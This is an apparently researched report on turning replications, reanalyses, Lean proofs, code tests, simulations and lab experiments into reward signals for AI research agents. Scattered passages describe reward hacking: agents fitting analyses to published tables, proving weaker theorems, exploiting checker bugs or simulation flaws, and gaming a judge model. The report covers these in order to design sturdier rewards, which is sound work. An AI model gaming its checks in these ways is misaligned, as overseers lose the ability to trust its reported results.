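*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, February 2026) describes a program that turns a paper and its codebook into instructions, writes code and runs it on the data. A language model compares the output with the published table and scores it from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the model lists the differences and the program revises its code, repeating this until the score reaches 95 or the program runs out of attempts. The researchers demonstrated it on one well-known sociology paper.

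The loop is useful for discovering a step that a paper omits, such as how the original team treated missing answers. But a score of 95 shows only that some analysis of the data gives the published table. If the table contains a mistake, the program may find an odd exclusion that reproduces it. Using the score as a training reward would therefore have the same fault as rewarding an agent for matching the paper. A trainer could avoid this by hiding the published numbers until the agent has finalized its code.

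When an agent fails to reproduce a result, either the agent or the paper could be at fault. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by using 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already classified as fully reproducible. An agent that fails on one of these has probably made a mistake or lacked a detail that the paper left out. The study also compares five papers from before the models' training data ended with five from after, to check whether the models relied on memory, though ten papers could reveal only a large difference. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) uses 221 tasks from 54 papers and examines what changes when the agent also has the paper, from which it could copy the answer.

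Agents can now run such checks on whole journals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the published data and code for 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%, but an article counts if any number in it or its appendix doesn't match. If every article reported 300 numbers, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a mismatch, 78% of articles would have at least one mismatch even though 99.5% of the numbers matched. A trainer should therefore ask whether the main result changed, not whether the agent found any discrepancy.

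### Missing files and false claims in machine learning

In machine learning, many reproductions fail because the checkers can't run the experiments, so these failures are little evidence of whether the claims are true. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies but had to drop eight because the data or hardware were unavailable. Of the remaining 22, six were fully reproducible and five partly. Where the original researchers had shared both code and data, 86% of the studies were fully or partly reproducible.

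In July 2026, SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had agents audit all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 104 of the papers had public code. In 34 papers, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and in eight they reproduced more than 80%. The fullest account of the audit is *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

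*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another Chinese news article, says that 92 papers had at least five checkable claims and describes 58 of them as no longer reproducible. But the 58 is 92 minus 34, and it includes papers for which the agents reproduced up to 40% of the claims, as well as papers whose experiments they couldn't run. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. Excluding experiments that the agents hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for raises the median to between 42% and 50%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be counted.

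The remaining failures also had various causes. Some packages lacked files or depended on software that no longer worked. Four papers relied on AI models that their providers have withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, whether or not the results were right. Other problems do count against a paper. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%.

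A larger and less controlled exercise ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, invited people to test ICML papers with coding agents. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) explains that participants published a logbook of their experiments, claim by claim, and an automated judge checked it. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people submitted 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted everything as reproduced in 266 papers (12%).

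These percentages are hard to interpret because the organisers had extracted about 16 claims per paper, and one bad claim may not affect the main result. Many inconclusive cases came from missing material or from experiments that were too small. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, and reviewers later found that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong. But other reported errors were real, including a flawed theorem and a program that optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. Some of the papers' authors confirmed the problems and began corrections.

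An audit of the code can find such mismatches without repeating an expensive experiment. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent could obtain code for 87 of them, in which it found 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the paper's description and what the program did. Only 8% of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% either incorrect or trivial. The agent's findings were usually accurate, but missing code is not evidence that a result is false.

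A trainer should record at least three outcomes for each claim: the result held up, the result changed, or nobody could run the test. Only a changed result counts against the claim, and only after someone has ruled out a mistake by the agent.

### Which errors each check can find

Rerunning a study's original code finds fewer errors than one might expect, because it repeats any mistakes in the code. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that growth was much lower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Recalculating their spreadsheet would have given the published number. As Kubota and colleagues recount, a later reanalysis found a spreadsheet error, selective exclusion of available data and an unusual way of weighting countries. Correcting these weakened the result substantially.

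| Problem | Rerun the original code | Write new code from the paper | Try other reasonable analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number printed in the paper | Finds it | Usually finds it | May find it |
| Coding slip | Repeats it | Often finds it | Often finds it |
| Result depends on one choice of method | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the alternatives include that choice |
| Result depends on a few observations | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the analyst leaves them out |
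| Chance pattern in the sample | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes weakens it |
| Unmeasured cause of both variables | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Invented but consistent data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Agents have recently become much better at finding coding slips by reading. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many known errors in policy evaluation papers a model could detect. The best models found about 30% at the start of 2025 and 99% in July 2026, but the 99% is for papers with a single error, and detection was worse when a paper contained several. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show when a person needed to check. Kubota and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that teams led by AI were worse than people at finding coding errors, but that evidence is probably out of date.

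An agent can also easily find results that depend on a few observations, since it can rerun an analysis hundreds of times, removing a different case each time. Schwartz and colleagues did this for 1,908 economics articles. In 963 of them, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of those estimates may have been close to zero, where a small change is a large percentage, so this doesn't show that half of the articles have fragile conclusions.

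Chance findings are much harder to detect. If luck in assigning the pupils produced the invented study's result, every rerun will still give r = 0.25. The analyst who adjusted for the previous year's scores got 0.12 because the adjustment removed some of the chance difference between the groups. No analysis of the file could have removed a difference in something nobody had recorded, such as how well the pupils slept before the test. Similarly, where parents choose whether to enrol their children, an analyst can adjust for the parents' ambition only if the file contains a measure of it.

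Invented data can pass every check. Arithmetic checks such as GRIM can catch a careless fabricator, but someone who generates a complete data file of 76 pupils with a correlation of 0.25 built in will have a reproducible result. That result may even be more robust than a real one, because the fabricator can leave out the awkward cases that make real results vary. Kubota and colleagues note that in most known cases the fabricators kept their raw data private. Rewarding researchers for sharing data would give fabricators a reason to invent the raw data too.

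### Why a reproduced result is weak evidence

Most of the errors that make published findings false are in the bottom half of that table, so a successful rerun should change an agent's beliefs very little. SCORE's results fit this. Abatayo and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from the whole project in *Assessments of credibility in the social and behavioural sciences* and, according to the Center for Open Science's summary, found that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another. This may be partly noise, since one replication or a few reanalyses measure a paper's reliability imprecisely. But a trainer can't assume that a paper that passes one test will pass another.

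A successful rerun is only weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of claims are true, and that rerunning the analysis succeeds for 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones. The rate is lower for false claims because some of them come from coding or reporting errors. By Bayes' rule, a successful rerun then raises the probability that a claim is true from 55% to about 58%.

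| Outcome of the rerun | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Before the rerun | 55% |
| Success | 58% |
| Failure, with all files available | 29% |
| Failure, counting missing files as failures | 50% |

A failed rerun is more informative than a successful one, but only if the trainer counts failures caused by missing files separately. The last row assumes that missing files prevent 30% of reruns, equally often for true and false claims. Most failures are then unrelated to whether the claim is true, and a trainer who marked all claims with failed reruns "false" would be wrong about half of them.

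Several successful reanalyses aren't independent evidence either. Unlike five studies with new pupils, five analyses of the same 76 pupils all share the same chance error. An agent that multiplied its odds once for each analysis would become far too confident.

### A reward for accurate reanalysis

The question "What does this analysis of these data give?" has a right answer even when the paper's claim is false. A trainer can therefore use reanalysis to teach sound methods without teaching the agent to believe the paper. The evidence suggests a reward along these lines:

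1. The trainer hides the paper's numerical results. The agent reads the methods and commits to the analysis that follows them most faithfully.
2. The agent runs that analysis. The trainer compares its result with the output of code that people have already checked, and pays for a match with that output, even if the printed table differs.
3. The agent sees the printed result and reports any discrepancy. It gets the same reward for correctly confirming the result as for correctly contradicting it.
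4. The agent estimates how often other reasonable analyses would support the paper's conclusion, and the trainer compares the estimate with analyses the agent hasn't seen.

The trainer can reward the last step with the formula used for the credibility scores, 1 − (*q* − *s*)², where *q* is now the agent's estimate of the share of unseen analyses that support the paper and *s* is the actual share. If three out of ten support it, an agent that estimates 30% earns 1. An agent that found a favourable analysis and estimates 100% earns 0.51, and one that dismisses the paper and estimates 0% earns 0.91. Searching for an analysis that matches the paper therefore no longer increases the reward. In contrast, the reward that Falck and colleagues used to train Faraday depended partly on agreement with the paper.

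Someone other than the agent has to supply the unseen analyses, or the agent could choose ten nearly identical ones and truthfully report that they agree. SCORE's 100 papers with at least five human analysts each are a good start, but with so few analysts, the observed share can easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Other models could supply more analyses. In the study of 180 papers, the range of Claude's estimates across its five runs generally followed a pattern similar to the human range. But models trained on similar text may share habits, so a trainer should compare the spread of their analyses with that of human analyses before relying on them. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) addresses this concern.

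The Hugging Face challenge shows why the reward also needs to cover claims that the agent can't test. Figures quoted under a post by the participant ProCreations fit this scoring rule: two points for a claim verified or falsified, one for a small "toy" test and none for an inconclusive result. The leading entry had 1,770 verified claims, 160 falsified ones and three toy tests, which gives exactly its 3,863 points. Rewarding verification and falsification equally is sensible. But an inconclusive result earns nothing and a wrong one apparently carries no penalty, so an unsure participant scores best by reporting the claim as verified or falsified anyway. Only eight of the leader's 1,941 claims were inconclusive, although the leader may also have chosen easy claims.

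A trainer could instead give 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for "cannot tell" and −3 for a wrong verdict. Guessing then raises the agent's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. When files are missing, the agent should earn the full point for listing them correctly, since that is the right answer.

All of this requires a complete record of what the agent did. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems released code, but only 38% released the random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) or activity logs needed to repeat a run. During training, the trainer controls the computer and can save everything, so there is little excuse for omitting the seeds or logs.

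Cost will decide where trainers can use such a reward. SAI estimated that fully rerunning a typical ICML oral paper costs about $8,900 at public cloud prices, and that 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. With eight attempts per question, as in the earlier GRPO example, one pass over a typical paper would cost about $71,000. A regression on a survey file often takes seconds on an ordinary computer, so the social sciences are a much cheaper place to start.

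## Getting ground truth from new experiments, code and proofs

Reanalysing a study's data can't correct a chance result or a biased sample. Testing whether the study's claim is true requires evidence that the original researchers didn't supply, such as a formal proof, a running program or a new measurement. Rewarding an agent on that evidence is the strongest remedy for wrong answer keys, but the evidence is much harder to get in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources in mathematics and program search, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

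| Verifier | What a pass establishes | Example of the cost | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | 3 to 28 minutes for a 17-million-line proof | The statement isn't the one people had in mind |
| Running code | The program works on the tested inputs | Often seconds | Untested inputs |
| Simulation | The idea works in the simulated world | Seconds to weeks | The simulation differs from reality |
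| Automated laboratory | A measured quantity changed in these samples | $1 million to $47 million for the equipment | Misread measurements |
| Ordinary laboratory | The effect appears again in similar conditions | $52,574 and almost four years per cancer biology paper | The set-up fails, or the sample is too small |
| Study of people | The effect appears in a new group | About 783 people to detect r = 0.10 | The sample is too small |

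### Proof checkers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so whether a proof passes doesn't depend on who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

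On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

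1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement alone in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

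In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took about 28 minutes on 80. No replication of a scientific finding is nearly as fast and as certain. A trainer who can run all four checks has a verifier with a *J* close to 1.

Leaving out the third check makes the verifier much weaker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the post's count as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in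 its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. But a trainer who rewarded any Lean file that compiled would reward an agent for proving something easier than the question.

The trainer can prevent this by writing the statement in a file that the agent can't edit, much as the volunteers did. The remaining risk is that the trainer makes a mistake in the statement. For example, if its assumptions contradict each other, an agent can prove anything from them, and every checker will accept the proof.

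Proof checkers can also have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but reinforcement learning would strengthen the behaviour if it ever earned a reward. The best protection is to use several independent checkers, including the two that have been formally proven not to accept false proofs.

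A checker may also fail to accept a correct proof. Older versions of two checkers could not process the Riemann proof because they didn't support one construction in it. Another checker hit its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A trainer should therefore record "could not process" separately from "invalid", as with failed reruns of old code.

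All this certainty applies to theorems. No proof can settle whether a training programme raises test scores.

### Code and simulations

Code is nearly as good a verifier when the claim is about what a program does. Fa and Culjak (2026) point out in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that a programming agent is in effect running experiments, because each failed test rules out a wrong program. Passing tests doesn't rule out every error, though. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 73% chance of passing three randomly chosen tests and a 0.5% chance of passing 50.

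An agent that analyses data can run its code successfully without testing its claim. For example, the regression on the 76 pupils will run without errors whether or not the training programme works. Machine learning is partly an exception, because many of its claims are about programs. If a paper reports that one training method beats another, an agent can run both on fresh data with new random seeds. This is a real replication, and it may require only computing time.

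Simulations extend this to physical questions but require an extra assumption. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, recommend using them as filters and warn against using them as substitutes for experiments. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate materials would work, and a simulation passes 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. It passes 9 good candidates and 99 bad ones. This is an excellent filter, because the laboratory tests 108 materials instead of 1,000 and still finds nine of the ten. But 92% of the candidates that pass don't work, so a trainer who rewarded the agent for every pass would mostly be rewarding failures. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them earn the reward without achieving the intended goal.

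Questions can also be about the simulation itself, so that it doesn't matter whether the simulation matches reality. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British research agency ARIA, describes virtual environments that follow invented laws of nature. An agent can't recall these laws from papers, so it has to find them by experiment, and the designers know the right answers exactly. Such environments can teach an agent how to investigate, although the laws it discovers there don't hold in the real world.

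### Automated laboratories

Companies that build automated laboratories cite problems with the published literature as one of their reasons. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) reprints the launch statement of Periodic Labs, which promises "valuable negative results which are seldom published". a16z, an investor in the company, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that published values for formation enthalpy, the heat a compound absorbs or releases as it forms from its elements, are so noisy that models trained on them don't predict well enough.

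Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, similarly argues in Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences AI that thinks outside the box* (2025) that a model can learn only so much from internet data and has to do experiments to learn science. The company's *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes a loop in which a reasoning model, tools, automation and verifiers work together and every experiment becomes training data.

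A strong argument for training agents on new experiments is that the data can include negative results. A laboratory that saves every run records all its failures, so the agent learns from results that publication hasn't filtered. The trainer also learns how many attempts preceded each success, which papers seldom report.

There is less evidence that these laboratories produce reliable discoveries. Beam (2026), in *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, states that Lila has generated trillions of tokens of scientific reasoning and data, and promises details of its discoveries later. The token count doesn't show how many experiments were informative or correct. Lila also claims to have developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort, but Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that this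 claim comes from a company case study and that nobody has independently established it.

In the best-documented success, an OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' robots ran more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and made protein 40% more cheaply than a published benchmark, according to Scientific American. This task suits reinforcement learning well because the laboratory can measure the output directly and the agent gets many attempts. But it is an optimisation task, so the agent didn't have to establish why a better recipe worked.

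A laboratory can run an experiment and still misinterpret the measurements. In 2023, researchers at A-Lab in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials without human help. They later had to correct the paper, after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The robots had carried out the reactions, but the dispute was over what they had made. If a trainer had rewarded an agent using the laboratory's own identification of each material, the agent would have learned any mistakes in those identifications.

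The same problem could affect a plan that Pandey, a researcher at Periodic Labs, describes in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*. An agent would look for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, and would get a larger reward for a higher critical temperature. The reward would come from physical measurements rather than a paper, but an agent that tries thousands of samples will also find the ones where a faulty contact looks like zero resistance. Only a repeated measurement, preferably with a different instrument, can distinguish these samples from real superconductors.

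### How many people a study needs

An experiment can be honest, well run and still too small to detect a real effect. For a correlation, the sample needed for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold is approximately

*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3,

where artanh is a function that leaves small correlations almost unchanged, so that artanh 0.10 is 0.1003. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance threshold, and 0.84, which gives the 80% power. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the sample:

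| True correlation | People needed for 80% power | Chance that a study of 123 people detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 80% |
| 0.19 | 215 | 56% |
| 0.125 | 500 | 28% |
| 0.10 | 783 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 3,137 | 8% |

A replication whose sample size was chosen to detect the published effect will therefore often miss a real effect that is smaller. The cancer biology project planned for at least 80% power to detect the published effects. A replication with 80% power had only about a 29% chance of detecting a real effect half as large as the published one.

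Such a study can be worse than useless as a verifier. Suppose the trainer asks whether an effect exists and marks "yes" as correct only if a new study of 123 people finds a significant one. For a real effect of r = 0.10, the trainer would reward "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time, so *J* for that claim is −0.60. Training then pushes the agent away from the truth, even if the trainer runs a new study each time the question comes up. With 783 people, *J* becomes +0.60. Claims with no effect have a *J* of +0.95 at either sample size. Underpowered experiments would therefore teach an agent to say "no" too often, which is the opposite of the bias it learns from published answer keys.

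The break-even point is 50% power, but a trainer should aim far higher. Alternatively, the trainer can give rewards only when results are conclusive. For example, if a study of 123 people finds a correlation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.27. That range includes both no effect and the published value, so the trainer should treat the question as unresolved.

The other option is to ask the agent for the probability that a study of this size will find a significant effect, and to score its answer with the squared-error reward used for credibility scores. The best answer is then 20% if the true correlation is 0.10 and 2.5% if there is no effect. Training on the small study no longer teaches the agent anything false, but the trainer needs many such studies to teach it much.

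### Replications that never give an answer

Laboratory experiments often end without a result that can be used to reward an agent. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that, of the cancer biology project's 193 experiments, the team published approved plans for 87, started 76 and finished 50.

Many of the problems began before any laboratory work. For 136 of the 193 experiments, the team needed a key material that wasn't for sale, such as a cell line or an antibody, and the original authors were willing to share it for 94 of those. In one case the authors were willing to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement to transfer it was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made its own copy.

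Other experiments failed in the lab. One aimed to test whether killing certain cells shrinks brain tumours. The team first needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to express an added gene, but never achieved this, despite new materials and advice from the original authors. It eventually stopped because of the cost. Errington and colleagues stress that such a failure leaves the original claim untested. The failure may still raise some doubt if it suggests that the original method couldn't have worked as described.

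The average cost per paper rose from a planned $25,000 to $52,574, and the total came to $1,524,640, excluding project staff and donated materials. (The article also gives about $53,000 as the cost per experiment, but the total matches that average only when divided among 29 papers. Divided among the 50 finished experiments, it is about $30,500 each.) Papers that were published took 197 weeks on average, including 90 weeks of laboratory work.

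The Brazilian project chose cheaper and simpler experiments, using only commercially available materials and excluding any replication estimated to cost more than 5,000 reais (about $1,300 at the time). Even so, 37 of the 180 planned replications never took place, mostly because laboratories left the project or missed the deadline, and in a few cases because nobody could get the materials.

The validation committee then rejected 53 of the remaining 143. Eighteen had departed too far from the agreed protocol. Twelve had counted the wrong thing as an independent observation. If a laboratory takes ten samples from one batch of cells, for instance, it has one independent observation rather than ten. Nine replications had too few observations, six had poor records, two had results that nobody could interpret, and the other six had several of these problems. Only half of the planned replications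 therefore produced a valid result, although the coordinators had chosen them partly for their feasibility.

A trainer who used laboratory results as rewards would have to plan for these losses and decide how to handle invalid runs. An agent should get no reward for a "refutation" until it has shown that its set-up works, for example by giving the cells a drug with a well-known effect and observing that effect.

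A run's validity should be judged before anyone sees the result. In the cancer project, peer reviewers had approved a plan to use cell lines different from the original ones. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers blamed the different cell lines. The Brazilian committee avoided this by judging each replication without seeing its outcome.

How much an agent may adjust the experiment also matters. The Brazilian coordinators distinguish "one-shot" replications, which follow a plan fixed in advance, from "best-shot" ones, in which a laboratory keeps adjusting the method. A one-shot replication can miss a real effect because of an unforeseen practical problem, while a best-shot replication can find a false effect if the laboratory stops adjusting when it gets the published result. An agent could get the method working in a pilot run, using only the known drug to check it,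 and then commit to a plan before testing the claim.

### Experiments designed to refute a claim

In an April 2026 paper, Fa and Culjak argue that agents can now produce plausible analyses faster than anyone can check them, so agents should use that speed to look for ways a claim could fail. Every claim would come with the best attempt to refute it, and reviewers would have agents attack the claim too. They would treat an agent's conclusion as a hypothesis until somebody has run an experiment.

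The invented training programme shows why more analysis often isn't enough. If ambitious parents enrol their children more often, an agent looking for evidence that the programme works can find higher scores among enrolled children in one school after another, even if the programme has no effect. An agent trying to refute the claim would look for a test in which the programme and the parents' ambition, as explanations, predict different results. It could suggest a lottery for places among the families that apply. The winners should score higher than the losers if the programme works, and about the same if the parents' ambition explains everything.

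Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can produce conflicting results. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relation. Both could choose which people to include and what to adjust for, as long as the choices were defensible. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006), while the second reported that they were 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

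The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second agent had found a less precise analysis, which isn't evidence that the relation is absent. The most serious objection to rewarding refutation is that an agent can succeed this way, by choosing noisy tests, just as one rewarded for confirming claims can succeed by trying many analyses. A trainer would have to count a refutation only if the test had high power, say 90%, to detect the smallest effect that matters, with that power and effect size fixed in advance.

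A system called POPPER already automates part of the idea. For each hypothesis, it designs a series of tests, each of which could contradict the hypothesis, and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. It does so by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. One standard conversion is

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*),

so a p-value of 0.01 gives 5, one of 0.04 gives 2.5, and one of 0.5 gives 0.71. The system multiplies the e-values as it goes. If the hypothesis is false, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs. Three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 give a product of 31, which is enough to accept the hypothesis. This removes the advantage of trying ten analyses and reporting the best one, provided that the product includes every test and that each remains valid given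 the earlier ones.

However, POPPER can't correct the data. Fa and Culjak point out that it has so far used only existing databases, so it can accept a statistical association as support for a biological mechanism that doesn't exist. They want agents to design physical experiments as well.

The argument from cost doesn't hold for cancer biology experiments. Running another analysis costs almost nothing, but running another of these experiments costs much more, and GRPO needs several attempts at each question. A failed prediction is also ambiguous, since the fault may lie in the set-up, as with the brain tumour cells. And an agent that picks the tests for its own claim has an incentive to choose ones the claim will pass. A second agent could pick them instead, but if it were rewarded for every claim it refuted, it would have the opposite bias. The safest arrangement is probably to have both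 agents predict the result of an agreed experiment, run it, and reward each agent for the accuracy of its prediction.

Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary because agents will eventually run automated laboratories themselves. A-Lab's corrected paper is a reason to doubt this, since controlling the robots didn't settle what the measurements meant.

### Spending a fixed testing budget

Generating ideas is becoming almost effortless, but testing them is not, so Tomašev and colleagues expect the main constraint on automated science to become deciding which ideas to test. A trainer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a study with 90% power to detect r = 0.10 takes about 1,050 people. At an assumed $10 per person, it costs roughly $10,000, so a trainer with $450,000 could run about 45 studies.

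Some claims are worth testing because many training tasks depend on them. For example, if a questionnaire doesn't measure anxiety, every answer key based on it is suspect. The next table lists four such claims. Until a claim is tested, the trainer uses the more probable answer as the key. Each test misses 10% of real effects and wrongly confirms 2.5% of false ones.

| Claim | Probability that it is true | Tasks that depend on it | Expected wrong keys, no test | Expected wrong keys, one test | Wrong keys avoided |
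|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| B | 80% | 200 | 40 | 17 | 23 |
| C | 95% | 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 30% | 100 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Claim A is the most uncertain, but testing it achieves little because only ten tasks depend on it. Claims B and D are much better to test. If some tests cost more than others, the trainer can divide the last column by the cost of each test.

Claim C has the most tasks, but one study can't improve its key. If the study finds no effect, the claim is still 66% likely to be true, because it is more likely that the study missed a real effect than that the claim is false. A trainer who automatically replaced the key with the study's result would raise the expected number of wrong keys from 20 to 38.

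A second study, run only if the first one fails, solves this. After two failures the probability that C is true drops to 17%, so the trainer can change the key. This plan reduces the expected number of wrong keys from 20 to 5. Since the second study is needed only 14% of the time, the plan costs about $11,400 on average. Testing A, B and D once and C up to twice takes at most five of the 45 studies and prevents about 68 wrong keys.

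The other 40 studies can measure how often a cheaper verifier is wrong. Suppose a language model judges 5,000 further claims, calling 3,000 true and 2,000 false. The trainer picks 20 claims at random from each group and tests them:

| | Judge says "true" | Judge says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims tested | 20 | 20 |
| Claims that held up | 14 | 6 |
| Estimated true claims in the group | 2,100 | 600 |
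| Estimated false claims in the group | 900 | 1,400 |

The judge therefore accepts about 2,100 of 2,700 true claims (78%) and 900 of 2,300 false ones (39%), which gives a *J* of 0.39. With only 40 tests, the 95% interval is roughly 0.11 to 0.67. This shows that the judge does better than chance, but not whether it is poor or fairly good. Testing 100 claims would narrow the interval to between 0.21 and 0.56. The studies can also give wrong results, and correcting for their 90% power raises the estimate of *J* to about 0.45.

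The trainer can use these error rates to adjust the rewards, but they don't identify which of the 4,960 untested claims the judge got wrong. The trainer must estimate the rates only from randomly chosen claims and leave out the results for A, B, C and D. The trainer picked those four for their importance, and the judge may do better or worse on well-known claims than on obscure ones.

The estimate also becomes outdated if the judge grades the agent's own findings. During training, the agent will produce more of whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes, so the share of accepted findings that are false can rise even if the judge hasn't changed. A trainer should therefore reserve part of the budget to test a new random sample of accepted findings periodically. If 14 of 20 held up at the start and only 7 of 20 do later, the agent has probably learned to exploit the judge, and further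 training against that judge will make the problem worse.

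## Testing whether a trained agent weighs evidence well

A trainer can test a finished agent by having it predict the results of other people's studies and by checking how accurately it reports its own research.

### Building the test

A useful forecasting test would work like this:

1. The trainer collects claims whose replication results nobody had published when the model's training text ended, and keeps the agent off the web during the test.
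2. The agent gives the probability that a large new study would find a significant effect in the stated direction. It then gives a verdict: true, false or "cannot tell".
3. The test includes plenty of claims that failed to replicate.
4. It also includes null results that large studies have confirmed.
5. The trainer scores each field separately.
6. The trainer changes the evidence in some papers and checks whether the agent's forecast changes too.

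In the test, the agent must give both a probability and a verdict because the two can be inconsistent. Under the scoring rule suggested earlier for reanalyses, an agent should give a verdict only if it is more than 75% sure, so one that gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and still calls it true isn't basing its verdict on its own estimate.

The failed claims and null results show which habit an agent has learned. The next table is a hypothetical example with four agents and a test of 160 claims. For simplicity, each agent gives the same forecast for every claim in a group.

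| Agent | 60 effects that replicated | 60 effects that failed | 40 confirmed null results | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects an effect | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.51 |
| Believes whatever the paper reports | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Doubts every effect | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Weighs the evidence | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.13 |

The believing agent and the doubting agent have the same overall score, so the trainer has to compare their scores on each group to tell them apart. Without the null results, the first two agents would look identical.

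To count as a confirmed null result, a replication should be large enough to rule out any effect that matters. Failing to reach significance isn't enough. For example, with about 1,540 people and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05.

Adding failures and null results to the test makes it unrepresentative of the field. Only 38% of the 160 claims have an effect that replicated, so an agent with accurate expectations about published papers would seem too optimistic. The trainer should therefore measure calibration on a separate random sample of the field's claims.

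### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model has already seen the answers. SCORE's results have been public since April 2026, so a model whose training text extends past that month may recall them instead of judging the papers. Using SCORE's outcomes in rewards causes the same problem. Some SCORE papers supplied several claims, so the trainer should not split one paper's claims between the training and test sets.

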